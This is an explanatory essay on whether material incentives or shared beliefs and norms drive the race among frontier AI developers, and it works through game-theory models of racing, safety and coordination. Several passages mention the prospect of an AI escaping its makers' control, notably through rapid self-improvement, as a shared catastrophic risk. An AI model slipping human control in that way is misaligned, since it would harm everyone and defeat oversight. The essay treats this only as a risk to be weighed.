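# Whether incentives or shared beliefs drive the race to develop AI

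## AI developers in a race, and two explanations of it

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A few companies compete, most of them American or Chinese, and American officials treat the result as a matter of national power. Racing here means developing AI faster, and with less precaution, than one would without rivals. A company that works fast because it wants the medicines and profits from AI sooner is not racing by this definition, since it would work just as fast alone.

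One explanation for the race between AI companies is that their incentives leave them no sensible alternative, so any competent people in their place would do the same. The other is that the race depends on what people in the field believe and regard as normal. If so, the companies could race much less under the same incentives.

### The companies and what they say

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. In late 2026, the leaders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Behind them are Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek.

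The leading models score close together and change places often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57 points, and Google's best model had 50. On 17 November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. A day later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Google's newest model, the company's fourth release in seven weeks, a score of 61. That put it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-6 Astra, that model would have ranked no higher than fifth by then.

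The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The gap between the leading American models and China's looks larger than the gaps among the American leaders. On the October list, the strongest open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it, or has promised to) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 46 points against the leader's 58.

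In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The statement gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

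Officials use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and also that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

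These statements are weak evidence about causes, because a company that raced out of ambition would also have good reason to blame its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Curi and colleagues also quote, notes that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. Finding out whether the pressure is real requires looking at what a company would gain and lose by hurrying.

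### A game for two labs

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two AI labs each decide whether to hurry or hold back. The table shows each lab's payoff, which is what it gets from an outcome. The payoffs here only rank the outcomes by each lab's preference, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

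| | Lab B holds back | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by hurrying. Hurrying is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. The same is true for B. So both hurry and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

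A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. The game's only equilibrium is for both labs to hurry. In an equilibrium, no actor gains by changing only its own choice, and here a lab that stopped hurrying alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1.

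The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Lab A doesn't need to guess what Lab B will do, or whether B is honest or reckless, because neither would change A's choice.

Neither choice is dominant if two of the payoffs are swapped, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each lab and hurrying alone only 3, perhaps because an AI built in haste endangers its own builder. A then does best by holding back if B holds back, and by hurrying if B hurries, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

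In a mixed case, A has the payoffs in the table and B has the altered ones. A hurries whatever B does. B would rather hold back if A did too, but it knows A's preferences, so it also hurries. One lab with a dominant reason to hurry is therefore enough to make both hurry, provided the other lab knows about it. If B is wrong about A, and A would have matched its restraint, both can still end up hurrying even though neither has a dominant reason to.

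### Racing and having reason to race

The table shows what follows from certain payoffs, but neither the table nor the speed of AI developers can show that they face those payoffs. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) illustrates this with chess champions who play aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes and recognition go to the winners at checkers. Although the champions are playing chess, the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, because playing chess is a bad strategy for winning the prizes. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't mean that speed is the best strategy, even for a purely selfish builder.

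Grace cares about the distinction because people use the word "race" to excuse moving fast despite great harm to others. They also use it to excuse giving up on coordination, on the assumption that the other players' incentives commit them to winning no matter what. Both excuses hold only if the incentives themselves have the structure of a race, which racing behaviour alone doesn't establish.

In Grace's second picture, which concerns the prize, several cities are each hauling a large wooden horse through their own gates, determined to finish before an enemy city gets one. Nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. Each city has to decide whether the others' pulling is a good enough reason to pull. The table's payoff of 4 for hurrying alone applies only if the horse holds treasure. If soldiers are likely enough, the city that wins the race gets the worst result in the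 table.

A reader on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ai as a trojan horse race*, argues that the analogy wrongly assumes a horse full of soldiers would ruin only the rival who has it. An AI that escaped its maker's control would ruin everyone, the reader says, so a developer loses the race if a rival's AI works and is ruined along with the rival if it fails.

This is a good objection, and it weakens the case for holding back when a rival is sure to go ahead, though how much depends on the details. Suppose each horse independently has a 30% chance of holding soldiers. One horse then puts the shared city at a 30% risk and two put it at 51%, so a second team that starts pulling adds 21 percentage points of risk, to itself as well as to everyone else. If only the first horse through the gate matters, the second adds no risk, and the choice depends on whose horse is safer. The commenter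 accepts that giving up the race makes sense if your competitors are better than you at making AI safe. But every team could believe it is the most careful and pull harder, though at most one would be right.

### What could move a lab

A lab's speed can depend on more than its real situation. Material payoffs, beliefs about the technology, beliefs about rivals, and the norms of the field could all affect how fast a lab works.

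Material payoffs are what an actor would gain or lose from each outcome, in money, power or safety, whatever it believes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) describes the current industry in these terms, as a handful of companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If a rushed AI would kill its makers along with everyone else, that loss is also part of their material payoffs, even if they never think of it.

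Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, so there is no record of its payoffs. Labs act on perceived payoffs, meaning what they believe they would gain or lose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that decision theory and game theory both evaluate a choice by the chooser's preferences over outcomes and beliefs about how likely those outcomes are. Two labs in identical positions could therefore put different numbers in the payoff table, depending on how large they think the prize and the danger are.

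Beliefs about the danger vary a lot, and so do people's responses to it. Curi and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger wrote this in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned to avoid contributing to the race. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The two agreed about the danger but judged the company differently, which suggests that belief in the danger does not by itself determine what a person will do.

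Other beliefs are about rivals, such as how far along they are, what they want, and whether they would hold back if you did. Bessent's remark about China expresses a belief of this kind. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that belief would be irrelevant to the decision, since pausing would be a mistake whatever China did. But Bessent gives China's refusal as the reason for not pausing. Taken literally, this implies that his best choice depends on China's, though an interview remark may not be precise enough to read that way.

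A norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. This is roughly the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, not a norm, because people would do it whatever they expected their neighbours to do or think. Someone who follows a rule only for fear of a fine is not following a norm either.

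Because norms depend on people's expectations of each other, they can persist even when few people like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. The same could happen in an AI lab if each researcher would prefer to go slower but supposes that the others would think less of anyone who proposed it.

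Amodei describes how approval and disapproval can also push AI companies toward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure is partly a norm and partly an incentive, because companies need recruits.

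### The two explanations defined

According to the incentive explanation, any competent, well-informed actor facing these material payoffs would race. According to the belief explanation, actors facing the same material payoffs would race much less if they had different beliefs or norms.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when one of the four factors changes and the rest stay the same. Suppose a law removes most of the profit from being first. The incentive explanation predicts that racing would decrease. The belief explanation allows for that, but also for racing to continue for a while because people still think of the field as a contest and admire whoever is ahead.

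If the payoffs stayed the same but every lab had an accurate picture of the technology, little would change under the incentive explanation, since well-informed actors race too. Under the belief explanation, a great deal could change if the labs had overrated the prize or underrated the danger. If the payoffs are those in the table, a lab with solid proof that its rival will hold back would still hurry, and would collect 4 instead of the 2 it had expected. A lab that was hurrying only out of fear of its rival would slow down once it had that proof.

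Finally, suppose the same companies were staffed by people from a profession that considers it a disgrace to rush a dangerous product. If incentives drive the race, the newcomers would soon be racing too, or would lose their place to people who did. If shared beliefs drive it, they could keep working slowly.

Both explanations could be partly right, since "much less" is a matter of degree and payoffs might account for some of the racing and beliefs for the rest. Some also object that the two factors cannot be separated, because beliefs help to create the payoffs. But the definitions are precise enough to sort cases, and three invented examples show how.

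A lab might wrongly think that a rival is ahead and cut its safety testing to catch up. The belief explanation fits this case if the lab would have kept its tests had it known the truth. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as requiring that each player's action be best given its beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs be correct. The mistaken lab meets only the first condition, so better information could change its choice. But if hurrying is the lab's dominant strategy, it would have cut the tests anyway, and the incentive explanation fits instead.

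The second lab has a founder who wants fame. Fame is a real gain, and the founder may be right about how to get it, so the decision to race need not involve a false belief. The case still fits mostly under the belief explanation, because an equally competent but less vain founder would not race in that position. Fame also depends on what other people admire. If AI researchers admired the lab that caught a dangerous flaw instead of the lab that released first, the same founder would have a reason to be careful. The belief explanation therefore covers the field's whole culture, including the true beliefs, false beliefs, norms and ambitions that people who build AI share and pass on to newcomers.

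The third lab would go bankrupt if it slowed. The incentive explanation fits this case best, since a new chief executive with different ideals would inherit the same debts. Real companies' finances make the case plausible. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion and its revenue at $81 billion a year, with OpenAI at $750 billion and about $70 billion. Each company has promised roughly eleven times its current annual revenue, which leaves little room for a slow year. But people chose to sign those contracts and investors chose to back them, presumably because they believed in a very large prize. A lab's incentives today may therefore result from what people believed some years ago.

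### What depends on the answer

If payoffs drive the race, changing the race requires changing the payoffs. Karpf reaches this conclusion, arguing that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. Good intentions inside one company would achieve little, because a company that acted on them would fall behind its competitors.

If beliefs and norms drive the race, the remedies are evidence about the danger, grounds for trusting rivals, and a change in what the field admires. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason of this kind for signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps establish common knowledge that AI developers may need to coordinate. When a thousand researchers learn that their colleagues share their worries, their expectations of one another might change even though their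 payoffs do not.

Companies' 2026 proposals to slow down draw on both explanations. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each company first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others can verify its promises and have grounds to trust it. The later steps are common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. These steps would change what a company or country stands to lose by holding back.

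Mistaking either explanation for the other could do harm. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not help, because a lab that believes its rival's promise to hold back still gains most by hurrying. Grace worries about the opposite error, that people who assume the incentives are fixed may never ask their rivals to slow down, even where the rivals would have agreed.

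## The argument that payoffs alone produce the race

The incentive explanation rests on four premises: being first is worth far more than being second, precautions slow development, the harm from haste falls on everyone rather than only on those who rushed, and nobody can enforce an agreement to slow down.

Suppose all of this is true, and a lab is deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. The delay gives a rival a better chance of finishing first, in which case the lab would lose most of what it hoped to gain. The tests guard against the lab's own mistakes, but a disaster at the rival would harm the lab just as much. The lab would gladly spend the three months if the rival did the same, but neither could hold the other to the deal. So both skip the tests, even if neither is reckless or vain.

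The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the argument but quotes a supporter's summary of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Stated only in words, the premises are too imprecise to settle much, because racing follows only if the prize is large enough compared with the danger. Several researchers have built models to find out how large it must be.

### When the prize outweighs the danger

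In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

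Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The higher chance brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. The table shows one country's expected payoff when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, which makes the gain 2.

| What happens | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
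|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| This country holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 3, it does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint can last if both countries expect it.

Accelerating remains the best reply to an accelerating rival however high c is, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications. If a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the shared cost, holding back would be the better reply even to an accelerating rival.

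The two countries also have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, and the payoffs represent those perceptions. If both came to believe that the danger was 3 instead of 1, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology had not changed. So the model supports the incentive explanation only if well-informed governments would judge the danger small compared with the advantage of winning. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise concludes that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

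AGI may take years to arrive, and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint can survive if its payoff per round is sufficiently higher than the payoff from accelerating alone, and the gap must be larger when AGI is more likely to arrive in each round. With the numbers above and c at 1, the gap must be 0.11 if that chance is 10%, and 1 if it is 50%. Two countries that cooperated while AGI seemed distant could therefore start racing when it seemed close.

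### How much safety a race costs

A lab can also cut its precautions by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that many later models build on, describes a race in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

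A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the second team, since that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of the leader's success. The second team is indifferent when

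s − D = s(1 − e), so s = D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses this level, or complete safety if D is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

Knowing more about capabilities doesn't reduce the risk. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. These results count against the hope that labs would slow down if they knew how far along their rivals were.

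Armstrong and colleagues count enmity as part of the payoffs, but it is at least partly an attitude. Two labs with the same technology, money and competitors could feel differently about losing, and in the example above that difference changes the risk from 70% to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A supporter of the belief explanation could therefore accept their whole model and cite the result about enmity as evidence.

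Enmity is also partly material, since a lab may dislike a rival's victory because of the profits it would lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, to causes that all the firms value as much as their own profits, the effect on safety is the same as halving enmity. The leader's safety level in the example would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, even with no change in how the firms felt about each other.

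### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, the risk is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms in the model race for it anyway.

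Wioletta Dziuda says in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

The May 2026 draft of economist David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a simpler model, in which two players can each launch AGI and the first to do so takes nearly everything. Suppose the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. Launching has an expected value of 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. Letting the other player launch has an expected value of −100, because the risk of disaster is the same and there is no prize. Launching is therefore better by 40, even though its expected value is negative.

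If each player would lose 2,000 in a disaster, launching is worth −960 and waiting −1,000, so the difference is still 40. The loss from a disaster lowers both values equally, so making the disaster worse doesn't deter anyone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players launch despite an expected loss. It runs from 20 to 220 in the first example and from 20 to 2,020 in the second.

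Tan contrasts the AGI model, in which waiting offers no protection, with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

The argument's weak point is the value of waiting, which is −100 only because Tan assumes that the other player will launch. If the other player also waited, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than the −60 from launching. Tan acknowledges this assumption, describing a race already under way in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. But whether a rival would go ahead is one of the main points on which the two explanations disagree, and the model cannot settle it.

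Tan also considers the case where each player thinks it is safer than the other. Suppose a lab thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, the advantage of launching rises from 40 to 60. If the loss would be 2,000, the advantage rises to 240. The more such a lab fears AI, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It depends on the lab's belief that it is more competent than its rival, which may be wrong.

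Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow rivals to respond more to each other. In their model, if one firm can convince the others that it will be slower and safer, they slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. That could not happen if full speed were a dominant strategy for every firm. Competition still makes firms move faster than they would like, but how fast they go depends on what each expects the others to do.

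### Splitting up the pressure to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much each incentive contributes. Gan models three equal labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

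When the labs race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit, the period takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. This rule doesn't take the public's losses into account, so the labs would want it out of self-interest alone.

Gan then asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the industry's accumulated hazard before a lab would accept it. One point is a reduction of 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. A quarter of a point is enough under the common rule, but a racing lab demands 8.3 points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of these, since later profits are worth less than earlier ones. Shared hazard accounts for another 0.50, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The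 contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

These figures exaggerate the contest's separate effect. If Gan removes only the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every other reason for speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

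The contest's average share also depends on the starting risk. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the share falls to 44%.

A more serious problem with using these numbers as evidence about causes is that Gan didn't observe how strongly the contest motivates labs. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. Discounting and shared hazard could justify only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so Gan attributed the other 7.5 to the contest, which assumes that payoffs explain everything. If labs overrate the prize, or if their staff simply admire speed, beliefs explain some of those 7.5 points, but the calculation would be the same.

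The fitted contest at least gives a sense of what the incentive explanation requires. In it, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three were level. This is a much weaker assumption than "winner takes all", and it doesn't seem outlandish for a software market.

### How much first place is worth

Supporters of racing usually have a larger payoff in mind than market share. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage."

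Scott Alexander disputes this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay from the time of GPT-4. He argues that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a somewhat worse version.

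Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case about nations. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, might require an AI many generations ahead of the competition, and such a lead would be hard to gain and keep. Rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs. A capable state can steal the leader's model, since no major AI company can yet keep out a determined intelligence service. A state that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

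Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the result in a payoff table for two rivals. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because of their doubts about a decisive advantage, they lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer dominant. This depends on the tie, because if racing alone were worth 3.5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but whether racing is dominant depends on the order of those numbers. Racing also remains the better reply to a rival who races, worth 1 against 0 for restraint, although they say they are unsure about that case.

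The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could improve itself. If each generation of AI builds the next one faster, a lead of a few months could become enormous before anybody caught up. Alexander accepted that this would be a real race but doubted it would happen, because the supply of computing power often limited progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, since better algorithms might produce large leads without more hardware.

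Both works answer that the winner of such a race probably couldn't keep the prize. Alexander argues that a lab whose AI goes from slightly superhuman to godlike overnight has had no chance to check that the AI still does what the lab wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country has an advantage only while it controls the AI, and that rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely.

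This argument is persuasive about the average case, but it won't stop a lab that believes it can keep control. Recursive self-improvement raises both the size of the prize and the risk of losing everything, and nobody has data on which effect is larger. So for the largest prize people mention, the incentive explanation depends on a belief about the future that well-informed people disagree about.

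The case for a race between companies doesn't require such a large prize. Edison and Ford got rich, and a firm can lose its customers and investors without anyone taking over the world. But a smaller prize is easier to outweigh. In the RAND model, reducing the difference between first and second place from 8 to 2 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.5, and a shared cost of 1 is then enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. The top of the rankings changed rapidly in late 2026, which suggests that leads haven't lasted so far, although a later one might.

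### What caution costs and who pays for haste

The models mostly assume that precaution slows a lab down, and the risk of disaster depends heavily on how much. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, two teams with enmity of 1 run a 50% risk of disaster. If capability matters twice as much relative to precaution, the risk falls to zero, because cutting corners gains a team too little to be worth it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward kinds of AI where recklessness brings little advantage.

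Haste can also delay AI development. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls it. Some people argue against slowing AI because safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so their work would slow too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next replaces it.

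Even when labs do more safety work, they may use the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% at all three labs leads them to increase the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. The model probably overstates how readily labs would speed up, because they take the extra computing power from serving customers and the model doesn't count the revenue they lose.

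These models assume that everyone suffers from one lab's haste. A lab can therefore ignore the part of the danger that falls on others, and being cautious does not protect a lab from its rivals' haste. Neither is true if the harm falls mainly on whoever was careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which unsafe developers move faster and save money but bear the risk personally. A developer in that race has a selfish reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

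Some AI harms fall mainly on the developer responsible, and others fall on everyone. A faulty product loses its maker customers and may bring lawsuits, while a loss of control over superintelligence would harm everyone. Tan proposes using legal liability to give the first kind more weight in developers' decisions. Courts couldn't collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough to sue over, so the threat of liability should discourage risky launches in general. In the model, the penalty must at least equal the total harm a disaster does to both players, which is twice the harm to one.

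### Slowing down without an enforcer

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured slowing down if everyone did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The paper then shows that firms may not need such an agreement to slow down.

Their model has two firms that keep developing AI until each decides to stop for good. More advanced AI brings higher profits, but developing it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. For example, a firm continues if one more month would raise its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. Eventually the risk outweighs the gain, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. At that point, the firms can stop without a signed agreement. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see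 this and stop too, because going on alone no longer pays.

This works only if each firm can see quickly and reliably what the other is doing. If news that one firm has stopped reaches the other too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens. It also does nothing to slow the firms before the danger becomes that large. Still, it weakens the premise considerably, because labs with good enough inspectors may not need a court or a treaty.

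Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related distinction between verification, which lets each side check whether the other is keeping its word, and enforcement, which penalizes a side that breaks it. They point out that Cold War rivals cooperated despite their hostility, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing limits on AI. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody loses by signing first. However, a winner with extremely powerful AI might be able to ignore the courts.

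Without any agreement, a single lab could still slow down and hope that the others follow. Gan estimates that this would have a modest effect. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties, so in Gan's model each lab still has as much to gain from speeding up as before.

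## Payoffs that allow both racing and restraint

The incentive explanation is strongest when a lab gains by hurrying no matter what its rivals do. In the RAND model, hurrying was no longer always best once the shared danger was large enough, because each country then did best by matching its rival. The same payoffs can then lead to a race or to restraint, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

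### When the winner may be the AI

Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that a shared danger makes the AI race different from a classic arms race. In an arms race, two countries may spend a lot without gaining on each other, but either could in theory pull ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move.

Grace compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but decides to sprint because Bob may do so anyway, and less carefully. Whether this is good reasoning depends on what Bob would otherwise have done. If he was going to walk, the sprinter has endangered the whole crowd unnecessarily.

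According to Grace, it also matters how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one party's precautions protect the others, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. Several later models quantify these factors.

The situation on the ice is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each player does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. Both players prefer the second, but if both are racing, neither can reach it by holding back alone.

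### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this game to the United States and China. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which would make winning the race very valuable. But they argue that this advantage would also make the race very dangerous, for three reasons. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a system stronger than every army would be catastrophic. And the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

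The table shows one country's payoffs in their example. (The printed version fits their text only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, so a country can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

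That low threshold comes from the 10, which Katzke and Futerman chose to represent an extreme preference for avoiding the race. If mutual restraint is worth R instead, the condition is

p > 1/(R − 1).

To choose restraint at R = 3, the country must think the other side's restraint is more likely than not. Below R = 2, racing alone beats mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. At R = 1.5, for example, the formula gives a required probability of 2, which is impossible.

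Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections needn't be perfect, since a country's confidence only has to pass the threshold. Inspections show each side what the other is doing, so neither can expect to race alone for long, even though they don't change what either side would gain by cheating on a rival that holds back.

Inspections can also reveal military secrets, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are visible from outside, and that it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second claim looks weak in 2026, because the companies with the most capable models sell them to the public. An inspector searching for a superintelligence project would have to look inside commercial companies.

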